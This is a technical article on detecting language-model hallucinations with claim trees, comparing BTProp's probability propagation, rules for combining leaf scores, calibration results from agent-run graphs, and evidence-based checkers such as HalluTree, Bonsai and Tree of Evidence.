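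The upward pass gives a probability only for the root. A second pass down the tree would give a probability for every claim, which in this example is 0.36 for the year and 0.76 for the physics. A reader could use these probabilities to decide which half of the sentence to check.

### What the arithmetic does to other trees

The same tables work less well on the tree about water on Mount Everest, in which all six claims scored at least 0.9. The false root starts at 0.67, rises to 0.83 after the split, and falls to 0.56 once the two contradicting premises and the correction are added. The tree has reduced the model's confidence in a false statement, but the statement is still rated more likely true than false, so whether a detector flags it depends on the threshold.

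In the example about stars, the root is true but has a score of only 0.1. It has one child that follows from it, scored 0.9, and one that contradicts it, scored 0.1. Both children support the root, but each is only weak evidence, so the root's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

One wrong date is easier to miss in a long sentence than in a short one, even though splitting sentences into claims is meant to make such errors easier to catch. Suppose the sentence about Curie made a third claim, also scored 0.95, with no corrections beneath it. The root's score would rise from 0.34 to 0.44, and a fourth such claim would raise it to 0.52, although the evidence against the year would be the same. This happens because a confident claim always counts in favor of the sentence it came from, and BTProp starts every sentence at an even chance of being true, however many claims it makes.

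### When the same error produces several scores

The recursion is exact, so any fault in the result comes from the assumptions behind it. The most doubtful assumption is that each score depends only on whether its own claim is true. In the worked example, splitting the sentence raised a false root from 0.67 to 0.83, although the split added no new information. If the model is confident that Curie moved in 1893, that confidence produces a high score for both the sentence and the claim about the year, but BTProp counts the two scores as separate evidence. If the sentence had made four claims, all scored at 0.95, the root would have reached 0.88.

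The size of the error depends on how often false claims score highly together. In BTProp's table, a false claim has a 0.32 chance of scoring 0.9 or more. BTProp treats the scores as independent, so it puts the chance of two false claims both scoring that high at 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. If a shared cause means that one scores that high whenever the other does, the true chance is 32%, about three times BTProp's estimate. This would be easy to test by taking pairs of claims labeled false from the same tree and counting how often both score highly.

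Other tree models face the same objection. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses a tree to weigh evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, assumes that a parent's children are independent once the parent's state is fixed. It compares the risk of counting the same evidence twice to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. It also suggests that the tree limits the effect of repeated evidence, which can affect the top of the tree only through a shared parent.

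That is half true of BTProp. In the worked example, no amount of evidence for the claim about the year can raise the root's score above 0.93, because the physics claim might still be false. But enough repeated evidence against the claim about the year will push the score arbitrarily close to zero.

Kohli measured how much repetition there is when separate models judge the same items. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

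9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The sentence pairs came from a collection known for disagreement among human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. Even so, these were different models from different companies. A BTProp tree takes all its scores from one model, so the errors in those scores may be even less independent.

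One way to avoid the assumption is to score claims in sequence. *Bonsai* (2025) breaks a claim into two parts and estimates the probability of one with the other given as evidence. A second part that nearly repeats the first should then count for less. The order of the parts affects the result, though, and trying every order takes far more computation as the tree grows.

### Corrections sampled from one model

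The three corrections in the worked example lower the root's score from 0.83 to 0.34, more than any other evidence in the tree does. That drop is justified only if each correction is a separate reason to doubt the claim.

The closest evidence on this comes from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models accept or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to misleading questions. Each model judged every item once with no randomness and three times at temperature 0.7, which BTProp also uses to sample its corrections. Li and Hai then estimated how strongly errors were correlated among items with the same correct verdict. A hidden Markov tree requires errors to be independent among such items.

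For repeated samples from one model, the correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority of three samples barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. For models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. These were yes-or-no votes. Two samples can both reject a claim but correct its date differently, so the sampled corrections in a tree may be somewhat less alike. But if three corrections provide only as much evidence as one, the root in the worked example should score 0.72 instead of 0.34.

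*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) seems to find the opposite, but its estimates contain no information about whether a model's attempts at the same problem were correlated. Several models made repeated attempts at olympiad maths problems, and all 19 estimates of this correlation were negative. The formula behind them gives −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts that include both right and wrong answers, so eight such attempts always give −0.143.

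Repeated samples from one model on one question are still independent if you know which way the model leans on that question. They are like rolls of the same loaded die, where the first roll helps a good deal in predicting the second, but only if you don't already know how the die is loaded. BTProp's calculation lacks this knowledge, because it takes into account whether a claim is true but not which way the model leans on the particular question.

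The fixed weights for corrections make the problem worse. Emission probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 imply that a correction with a 50% prior is 80% likely to be true. But at most one of the three years can be right, so no more than a third of these corrections can be true.

The method also needs a rule for duplicate corrections. Suppose all five samples give 1891. The root's score falls to 0.08 if the program keeps five identical corrections, but only to 0.72 if it merges them into one. With merging, a model that consistently gives the right year lowers the false claim's score less than a model that guesses three different years. Neither result is satisfactory. A better method would keep one copy of each correction and use labeled claims to measure how much weight it should get for a given number of agreeing samples.

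The correlation of 0.6 between model families also limits how much BTProp could gain by taking some of the corrections from a second model. Changing the prompt looks less promising than adding a second model. When Nitarach varied the reasoning strategy across attempts at each problem, the best mixtures solved 40 of 50 problems, compared with an average of 39.3 with identical prompts.

Assuming that errors are independent may harm the probabilities more than the decisions, which is an argument for keeping the assumption. Li and Hai compared voting rules chosen with and without the measured correlations between errors. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the rule as if errors were independent lowered the loss to 52.50, and including the correlations lowered it only a little more, to 50.77. BTProp might likewise rank statements fairly well while its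 probabilities are too extreme. That possibility is a reason to be careful with a root probability of 0.08, but the method may still be worth keeping.

### Emissions from one model and one topic

Hou and colleagues estimated the emission table with GPT-3.5 on biographies, then also used it for Llama 3 8B and for statements about physics, chemistry and computing. BTProp still beat the earlier detectors on those subjects, so the table was at least usable. But the six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested differed too much in calibration for one table to describe them all.

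Even within one model, the table describes whole sentences, while most claims in a tree are fragments or explanations. A false sentence in a biography can score high because it contains three correct facts and only one wrong date, but a false atomic claim has no correct part to raise its score. The table also averages over different kinds of error, including the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found harder to detect. For those errors, a high score should count for less than the table indicates.

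Experiments suggest that calibration should be measured again for each new subject. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted curves that convert the scores of answer-grading language models into probabilities, then applied curves fitted on one task, such as maths, to another, such as reading comprehension. These curves did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a simpler curve fitted to 16 labeled examples from the new task. Each test set had only 24 items, so the results of single transfers are noisy, but there were hundreds of transfers.

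Confidence thresholds also transfer badly between question sets. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. A Llama model answered 69.5% of the questions in a new set when the threshold came from that set, but 28.8% when it came from another set of multiple-choice questions. A Qwen and a Gemma model answered none of the questions when the threshold came from the other set.

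AUROC doesn't measure calibration. As Afrin and Shihab point out, it stays the same under any curve that always converts higher scores into higher probabilities. Starting every root at a 50% chance of being true therefore doesn't affect AUROC. If only three statements in ten were true, a root with a probability of 0.67 should have 0.47, but every other root would shift in the same direction and the ranking wouldn't change.

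The emission table, by contrast, affects how much each part of a tree counts relative to the others. With the published table, a statement with no children and a score of 0.95 gets a probability of 0.67, while the sentence about Curie gets 0.72 when it has two children and a single correction. If another model gave scores of 0.9 or more to half of all false claims instead of 32%, with everything else unchanged, the probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.48, reversing the order.

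The balance between scores and corrections is especially likely to change with the subject. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports signs that the relation between a model's word probabilities and the agreement among its sampled answers differs from one dataset to another. BTProp uses both, so a new subject needs new emission probabilities for the corrections as well as the scored claims. The table has eight independent numbers and the corrections add two more, so 16 labels would be too few. A few hundred labeled claims from the new subject, scored by the model that will do the checking, would be more realistic. Merging the four lower ranges into one would reduce the number needed.

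## Choosing a rule to combine scores

BTProp needs labeled claims to combine scores, and the labels must suit both the model and the subject. Simpler rules, which need no labels, treat the leaf scores as accurate and combine them into one number with a short formula.

These rules apply only to claims from a split, where the root is true exactly when every leaf is true. Premises and corrections need different rules. If the root says that Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1893, a high score for the correction "1891" should lower the root's probability, but multiplying or averaging the scores would treat it as evidence for the root.

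### Seven rules on the same scores

The table shows the result of applying each rule to three sets of leaf scores. The BTProp row uses the emission table for GPT-3.5 and an assumed root score of 0.95.

| Rule | Calculation | Five leaves at 0.95 | Four at 0.95, one at 0.10 | Twenty at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Accept if every leaf scores at least 0.5 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
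| Product | Multiply the scores | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Minimum (upper Fréchet bound) | Take the lowest score | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | Subtract each leaf's doubt from 1, stopping at 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by their number | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | Take the nth root of the product of n scores | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| BTProp | Upward pass with emission probabilities | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.999 |

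The first rule gives a verdict instead of a probability. *VeriTrail* (2025), a system that checks claims against source material, counts a claim as "Fully Supported" only if the evidence supports every part of it. For example, evidence that a company acquired two startups in 2020 would not fully support the claim that it acquired them that year as part of its expansion into healthcare.

If the scores are accurate and the leaves are independent, the product is the probability that every leaf is true. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of leaves that are true. A sentence with four solid claims and one bad one can have a mean of 0.78, even though the whole sentence is much less likely than that to be true.

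The two Fréchet bounds show how much independence matters. Suppose 100 sentences contain five claims each, and each of the five is true in 95 of the sentences. If the errors always occur together, 5 sentences contain errors and 95 are entirely true. If no two errors fall in the same sentence, 25 sentences contain an error and 75 are entirely true. The probability that a sentence is entirely true must therefore lie between 0.75 and 0.95, however the claims depend on each other. Independence gives 0.77, close to the lower bound, because rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

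BTProp's row differs from all the others. A single leaf at 0.10 barely lowers the root. As a sentence gets longer, the product falls but BTProp's probability rises, because BTProp treats each confident claim as evidence for the sentence.

Real errors are not independent, but multiplying probabilities can still give a close estimate. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) had models assess medical trials for risk of bias, a task with ten questions whose answers are constrained by earlier ones. Qwen3 32B satisfied 80.83% of these constraints. If its errors were independent, it would have satisfied all ten in 11.9% of trials (0.8083¹⁰), and it did so in 8.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was 89.35% and the observed rate was 88.99%.

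Both observed rates are slightly lower than the estimates, even though clustered errors should make them higher. One likely reason is that some questions are harder than others, since the product of ten unequal rates is always lower than their average raised to the tenth power. These numbers are measured success rates, so they support multiplying accurate probabilities, but a model's confidence scores usually are not accurate probabilities.

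### Long sentences and fine splits

Multiplying the scores of twenty claims, each scored 0.95, gives 0.36. Whether this low score is a fault depends on where the claims came from. If a sentence states twenty separate facts, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, then 0.36 is correct because the sentence probably contains an error.

If a decomposer only cuts the same content into smaller pieces, the combined probability should not change. When a statement with a probability of 0.95 is split into five independent, equally probable parts, each part needs a score of about 0.99. A model that gives 0.95 to claims of every size will make a finely split sentence look less likely than a coarsely split one, even when both say the same thing.

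Multiplying leaf scores causes trouble when a system compares statements with different numbers of leaves. *Bonsai* turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a tree and picks the one with the best score, and it reports that multiplying penalized answers with more leaves. Suppose the right answer has eight leaves at 0.9 and a wrong one has two at 0.7. The products are 0.43 and 0.49, so the wrong answer wins. Taking the mean instead gives 0.9 and 0.7, which ranks the right answer first.

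The developers therefore averaged the leaves on TVQA, a set of questions about television episodes where the number of leaves varied between answers. They kept multiplication for science questions, where answers had similar numbers of leaves. They admit that the mean penalizes an answer with one very unlikely leaf too lightly. As an alternative, they showed the scored leaves to GPT-4o and let it choose. This raised accuracy from 65.5% to 68.8% on TVQA and from 87.7% to 95.6% on the science questions, but nobody can check how GPT-4o weighed the leaves.

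Averaging is also the natural choice for estimating how much of an answer is true. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the mean of the claim scores was the best overall predictor of the share of correct claims. Using the minimum instead lowered the correlation with that share by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This result doesn't count against using the minimum in a claim tree, because one false claim among twenty makes the root false even though it hardly changes the share of correct claims.

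Multiplying scores also requires each score to concern only its own claim. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers models that score each step of a maths solution. If the score is the probability that the step is correct, taking the product or the minimum is reasonable. But some models instead estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step onward. Multiplying those scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and using only the last step's score worked better. A claim tree could have the same problem if the scoring prompt included the whole sentence and uncertainty about one date lowered the model's score for every claim.

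Scoring the leaves in sequence, as *Bonsai* can, would account for dependence between them. If the first of five leaves scores 0.95 and each of the others scores 0.99 given the ones before it, the root gets 0.91 instead of 0.77. King and colleagues derive this rule for their own graphs but don't use it, partly because it makes the questions more complicated.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

Confidence Reasoning Graphs, the system that King and colleagues built, uses the ordinary product. Because it judges the work of AI agents and not the truth of a text, its results are only indirect evidence about hallucination detection. It works from the record of a single run and needs neither word probabilities nor labeled data. There are four steps:

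1. **Split the claim.** A language model repeatedly divides or restates the claim that the agent succeeded. The prompt defines success for the type of work. For software, the agent must meet every requirement and break nothing that worked before.
2. **Attach evidence.** The model lists relevant events from the run, cites the steps where they occurred and links each event to one or more leaves. A link can mark the event as supporting the leaf, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
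3. **Score the leaves.** In a separate request for each leaf, a model sees the evidence for that leaf and a shortened record of the run. It states its confidence as a whole-number percentage.
4. **Multiply.** The product of the leaf scores is the confidence in the root.

Suppose one leaf is the claim that a repaired loop processes every item exactly once. If the agent ran the code at step 14 and got the right output, that step supports the leaf. If the agent later gave up on running the project's full test suite because some software wouldn't install, those steps don't verify the leaf. The scoring prompt instructs the model not to treat missing verification as proof that the claim is false.

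Unlike BTProp, the system can split a claim several times. King and colleagues set a limit of five levels, and in their tests no graph went deeper than five even when they allowed eight.

One of their examples shows the length problem. An agent had to enroll an employee in health insurance, which meant opening a case, setting its status, creating and linking a survey, updating the survey's status and sending a notification. The leaves for these steps scored between 0.93 and 0.96. Their product was 0.71, and the claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the root score to 0.58, even though the agent had succeeded.

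The method is fairly cheap. Building and scoring a graph with Qwen-3.8 27B cost $0.04 to $0.07, while the agent runs cost $0.15 to $1.06 on average, depending on the benchmark. Longer reasoning nearly doubled the model's output, from 5,300 to 10,400 tokens, but did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The same graphs under different rules

Few studies compare rules on the same claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), for example, uses a language model to combine the verdicts on sub-claims and leaves a systematic comparison with fixed or learned rules to future work.

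King and colleagues compared rules by keeping the graphs and leaf scores from Qwen-3.8 27B fixed and changing only the rule for combining scores. They used 192 agent runs on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office workflows, and 187 on SWE-Smith, a set of synthetic software problems.

Their main measure is calibration error. They sort the runs by confidence, divide them into ten groups of about equal size, and find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group. The calibration error is the average gap, so lower is better.

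| Rule | Calibration error, office workflows | AUROC, office workflows | Calibration error, SWE-Smith | AUROC, SWE-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| BTProp with learned emissions | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean of the leaves | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
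| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The product was much better calibrated than BTProp's rule on the office workflows, but BTProp did better on SWE-Smith. BTProp also had the advantage of labeled data, which King and colleagues wanted to do without. But King and colleagues' graphs contain only splits, so the comparison leaves out corrections, the only kind of child that improved BTProp's results when used alone.

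The rules fall in a different order when they are judged on ranking. On the office workflows, the minimum and both means had a higher AUROC than the product. The geometric mean is the product adjusted for the number of leaves, so the two rules would rank the runs identically if every graph had the same number. The difference between their AUROCs (0.72 for the geometric mean and 0.67 for the product) must therefore come from variation in the number of leaves. On these tasks, a larger graph was apparently a poor reason to expect failure.

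Each set has fewer than 200 runs, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. On SWE-Smith, every rule had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. If the leaf scores contain little information about which runs failed, no rule for combining them can add that information.

### Whether the product only lowers scores

King and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed, using 495 development runs.

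| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in terms of a graph, then states one confidence score | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| The model sees a finished graph, then states one confidence score | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| The model scores each leaf and a program multiplies the scores | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from scoring the leaves separately and multiplying their scores, and building the graph added little. The full method was worse at ranking than asking the model for one number after suggesting that it think in terms of claims and evidence.

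This pattern may arise simply because the model is overconfident and multiplying several numbers below 1 gives a lower number. If so, anything else that lowered the scores might work as well.

Temperature scaling is a standard way to do that. It converts a score into log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back. For example, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a temperature of 3 gives 0.98, which converts back to a score of 0.73. This scaling does not change AUROC. King and colleagues chose a temperature for each method on labeled development data and applied it to the main test runs. The table compares their graphs with asking Qwen-3.8 27B directly for its confidence.

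| Tasks | Direct question | Direct question, scaled | Graph | Graph, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Long tasks (SkillsBench) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Temperature scaling cut the graphs' advantage in calibration error from 0.36 to 0.09 on the office workflows and from 0.30 to 0.08 on the long tasks. Most of the graphs' benefit on those two benchmarks therefore came from lowering scores that were too high. Scaling made both methods worse on the software fixes, where the temperature from the development data was evidently a poor fit. The graphs kept a modest lead on all three benchmarks.

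This test scaled whole methods rather than the competing rules on identical graphs, so it can't show whether a scaled mean would be as well calibrated as the product. It might be, given that the mean ranked the office runs better. King and colleagues could test this with little extra work because they already have the leaf scores.

The results with GPT-5.6 Sol are a stronger reason for doubt. On the office workflows, agents succeeded in about 39% of runs, but the average confidence from GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs was 0.15. Multiplying the scores had turned strong overconfidence into underconfidence. Multiplication lowers the root's score by an amount that depends on the number of leaves and their scores, without measuring how overconfident the model is. With Qwen, that amount happened to be about right.

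The root can also be well calibrated when the leaves are not. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wrong ten-step solution in which every step has a confidence of 80%. The product is 11%, which is sensible for a wrong solution, although the individual scores are too high. If the rule is the minimum, the model can reach 11% only by giving that score to its most doubtful step.

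They trained two versions of a small Qwen model to state a confidence for each step of a maths solution, rewarding one according to the product of its step scores and the other according to the minimum. On 100 very hard competition problems, the product version was better calibrated for whole solutions, with a calibration error of 0.166 against 0.220. The minimum version was better calibrated for single steps, at 0.258 against 0.311, and better at telling right steps from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.741. The calibration errors aren't comparable with those of King and colleagues, who used a slightly different measure. The results suggest that a reliable root score doesn't guarantee reliable leaf scores, which matters to anyone trying to find the false claim in a sentence.

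### Matching the rule to its use

The minimum is a good default for ranking statements so that a person can check the worst ones first. It did as well as any other rule on the office workflows, it doesn't penalize long sentences just for having more claims, and it shows which claim to check. The geometric mean ranked the runs equally well, but it lets several strong claims partly hide a weak one, and the arithmetic mean hides it even more.

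Without labels, the product is the best starting point for combining probabilities. The product's average can be far too low, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only labeled examples can reveal that. With enough labeled examples, it makes sense to correct the scores too, using either temperature scaling or emission probabilities like BTProp's. For a tree that also contains premises and corrections, a program could use BTProp to estimate the probability of each atomic claim from the evidence beneath it, then multiply those probabilities. King and colleagues could not test this combination on the graphs they compared.

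Strict acceptance means approving a sentence only if it is very unlikely to contain any error. A fixed pass mark for each leaf doesn't ensure this, since twenty leaves at 0.95 could all pass even though their combined doubt is large. A better rule, based on the lower Fréchet bound, sets a limit on the total doubt and divides it among the leaves. If the limit is 5% and is split equally, each of five leaves needs a score of at least 0.99, and each of twenty needs at least 0.9975.

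Safety engineers use the same arithmetic for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building them, multiplies the confidence in independent sub-claims. When the reasoning is not strictly deductive, it adds the doubts instead, a rule it describes as sound but often very conservative. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both rules to part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. Each of the seven components in that part needed a confidence of 99.3% for the conclusion to reach 95%. Both rules gave this figure because their results are nearly equal when every doubt is small.

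King and colleagues also tested the rules on decisions, using a score that rewards accepting good results and heavily penalizes accepting bad ones. A successful run with confidence c earns c points, and a failed one earns c + ln(1 − c). At a confidence of 0.9, a success earns 0.9 points and a failure loses 1.4. On the office workflows, the average score was 0.08 for the product, 0.06 for the lower bound, −0.07 for the minimum and −0.43 for the arithmetic mean. The minimum and the mean therefore did worse than rejecting every run, which would have scored 0.

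A rule's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the leaf scores, however strict the rule is. With a model as overconfident as GPT-3.5, a limit of 0.9975 on raw scores would reject many true sentences and still accept a falsehood to which the model gave full confidence.

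## Checking the claims against outside evidence

If a model rates a falsehood highly everywhere in the tree, no rule for combining the scores can catch it, but checking the claim against an outside document can. Examining the model's internal activity solves only part of the problem. When Tan and colleagues tested classifiers trained on this kind of activity, the classifiers also did worse on errors that the model makes every time than on errors that vary.

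To check a leaf against documents, a program finds passages relevant to the claim, and a model reads them and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence". In a test of faithfulness, "no evidence" counts as a fault, but in a test of truth it may only mean that the search missed the right page.

BTProp could use these verdicts in place of confidence scores if someone first measured how often true and false claims receive each one. Suppose 70% of true claims are judged supported, 25% have no evidence and 5% are contradicted, while for false claims the figures are 10%, 50% and 40%. A claim that started with an even chance of being true would then have a probability of 0.88 if supported, 0.33 if no evidence was found and 0.11 if contradicted. Finding no evidence would count against a claim, but much less than finding a contradiction. Errors should also be less correlated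 than in a tree scored from one model's memory, although two leaves checked against the same mistaken page would still share its mistake.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately. It tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 293 claims from three fact-checking collections. In one condition, the program searched tiny stores that held only evidence chosen by human annotators. In the other, it searched full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages.

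With the tiny stores, a single search gave the model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labeled true or false, and the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on 15 of those 33. It decided on the other 18, but automatic rules meant to block unfounded verdicts overturned its decisions.

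One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The model reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted and marked the sentence as refuting it, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it had no supporting passage. Another search could not have fixed this. On the collection of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%, one point below the score from always answering "refuted".

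Finding the evidence became the harder part with the full collections, where accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from claims that annotators had labeled as lacking evidence, probably because a collection of millions of passages nearly always contains something that looks relevant. More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. In the tiny stores, programs that decided after each search whether to search again made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. In a later run on the full collections with a steadier server setup, the simplest of these programs gained one to four points.

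These results come from one small model, and Pavlíček and colleagues had used the 293 claims while developing the system. Regardless of the exact numbers, a tree should store the passages behind each leaf and the model's first verdict, because you can't tell from the final score which step failed.

### Stated facts and inferences

Reading is especially hard when no passage states the claim outright. HalluTree, which Oomen and colleagues built to check summaries against their sources, handles such claims separately. GPT-4o first splits a summary into subclaims about the size of a clause, then sorts them into three kinds:

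- Extractive: the source directly states or contradicts the subclaim.
- Inferential: someone would have to reason from the source to judge it.
- Unverifiable: the subclaim is an opinion, or background knowledge that isn't about the source's subject, such as a unit conversion. HalluTree ignores these.

Two small detectors, LettuceDetect and MiniCheck-FT5, check each extractive subclaim. HalluTree rejects the subclaim only if both detectors do, so one mistaken approval lets an error through. GPT-4o then collects quotations from the source to display beneath the subclaim. Because this happens after the verdict, the quotations help a reader check the verdict but don't show how the detectors reached it.

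GPT-4o lists facts that might settle an inferential subclaim. These can come from the source or from general knowledge, but the model may not add outside facts about the source's subject. If the source says that a chemist at Bayer first synthesized aspirin in 1897, the model can add the current year and conclude that this happened more than a century ago. The model gives a first judgment, writes out its reasoning as numbered steps that cite earlier steps, and checks each step. If it finds a mistake, it corrects the judgment.

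One subclaim was that SriLankan Airlines operates only Airbus aircraft, apart from its discontinued air taxis. The source confirmed that the airline had abandoned an air taxi service but did not describe the current fleet, so HalluTree marked the subclaim as unsupported. The written steps show which half lacked evidence. The whole summary passes only if every verifiable subclaim passes.

Oomen and colleagues tested HalluTree on five datasets from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking text against a source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts a system accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects, so guessing scores about 50%. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, gives a single verdict without a tree.

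| Test set | Inferential subclaims (%) | HalluTree | All treated as extractive | All treated as inferential | Bespoke-MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 2.1 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum (news) | 49.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 77.8 |
| TofuEval MediaS (media) | 14.4 | 66.4 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 76.0 |
| TofuEval MeetingB (meetings) | 18.8 | 79.8 | 68.6 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
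| WiCE (Wikipedia) | 58.0 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Average | | 74.6 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 76.1 |

Sorting the subclaims by type worked better than checking them all the same way. But the size of the benefit on AggreFact-CNN is puzzling, because only 2.1% of subclaims there were inferential, yet treating them as extractive lowered the score by ten points. That could happen if the set contains few unsupported summaries and several of them depended on those subclaims, in which case a handful of cases would decide the result.

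Splitting texts into subclaims did not help the small detectors. LettuceDetect averaged 68.1% and MiniCheck-FT5 73.5% when they judged whole texts, but together they averaged 67.2% on subclaims. The requirement that both detectors reject a subclaim probably explains much of the lower score.

The gap of 1.5 points between HalluTree and Bespoke-MiniCheck is too small to settle which is more accurate. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average of 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck over all 11 datasets in the benchmark, but HalluTree has not been tested on six of them. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an audit of LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark, which found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. HalluTree's advantage is that it shows its reasoning, but this requires several calls to a large model for every summary.

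### Adjusting a probability one piece of evidence at a time

HalluTree's verdicts are yes or no, so they don't distinguish strong support from weak support. *Bonsai* gives each leaf a probability instead. It splits a statement, usually in two, and keeps splitting the parts until they are atomic or the tree reaches a depth limit. It can draw evidence from text, images, video and sound because it first converts them all into short written observations. A ranking model then picks the observations most relevant to each leaf, typically three to ten.

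To score a leaf, a language model starts from a general description of the situation and gives an initial probability, called the anchor. It then reads the observations in order and revises the probability after each one. This method, called "anchoring and adjustment", takes its name from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used the term for a habit that biases human estimates.

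A published example concerns the claim that the first photons will be captured on the Webb space telescope's primary camera. The evidence came from a video:

| Observation | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| An Ariane 6 rocket is visible | 30% |
| The telescope appears in its deployed shape | 70% |
| The telescope's name is on the side of the rocket | 80% |

The record is easy to follow, and it shows that the model mistook evidence about the video's topic for evidence for the claim. All three observations suggest that the video is about the Webb telescope, but none identifies the instrument that will capture the first photons. A claim naming the wrong camera would presumably have scored just as well. The first observation is also wrong if it describes Webb's launch, because Webb launched on an Ariane 5.

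Human judges estimated how likely each of 3,600 ambiguous photographs was to show a certain event, and the scoring method matched their estimates better than the alternatives did. This comparison tests whether a model's uncertainty resembles a person's, but it does not test calibration.

Bonsai's other tests are multiple-choice questions. With a fixed rule for combining leaves, it beat the best earlier system that also showed its reasoning by 8.5 points on science questions, and the best competing system by 7.7 points on questions about television episodes. GPT-4o, answering a related set of science questions without consulting any documents, scored 8.3 points higher than Bonsai. Multiple choice is easier than hallucination detection in one important way, because one option is always right and the system only has to rank them. A hallucination detector may have to judge a false statement without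 a true alternative to compare it with.

In a test with 46 news videos, Bonsai first extracted observations using a general question and chose the right statement for 76% of the videos. When it processed the videos again with the leaf claims as a guide, accuracy rose to 89%, evidently because the claims directed it to details that a general description had left out. The gain amounts to about six videos, so its size is uncertain, but it contrasts with the results of the extra searches that Pavlíček and colleagues tested. Searching again is more likely to help when the first search was done without knowing what to look for.

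### Searching before splitting

Both of these systems split a statement before they know whether splitting is necessary. Tree of Evidence, the system in *ToE*, looks for evidence on the whole claim first. It works as follows:

1. **Search.** A small trained program chooses where to look: the general web, Wikipedia, scientific papers, fact-checking sites, social media or Reddit. It can also search specifically for counter-evidence, or stop. It collects at most ten documents per claim.
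2. **Read.** A language model extracts the relevant statements from each document and records whether the document supports the claim, opposes it or is neutral, and whether its source is authoritative.
3. **Score.** A second trained network gives the claim two numbers. Veracity is the probability that it is true, and reliability is how far the evidence justifies that probability.
4. **Split.** If reliability is below 0.7, a language model divides the claim into two to four weighted subclaims, and the system searches for evidence on each of them in turn.
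5. **Combine and prune.** The system passes the scores up the tree. When a claim has a reliability above 0.7 and a veracity below 0.3 or above 0.7, the system drops any unchecked claims beneath it.

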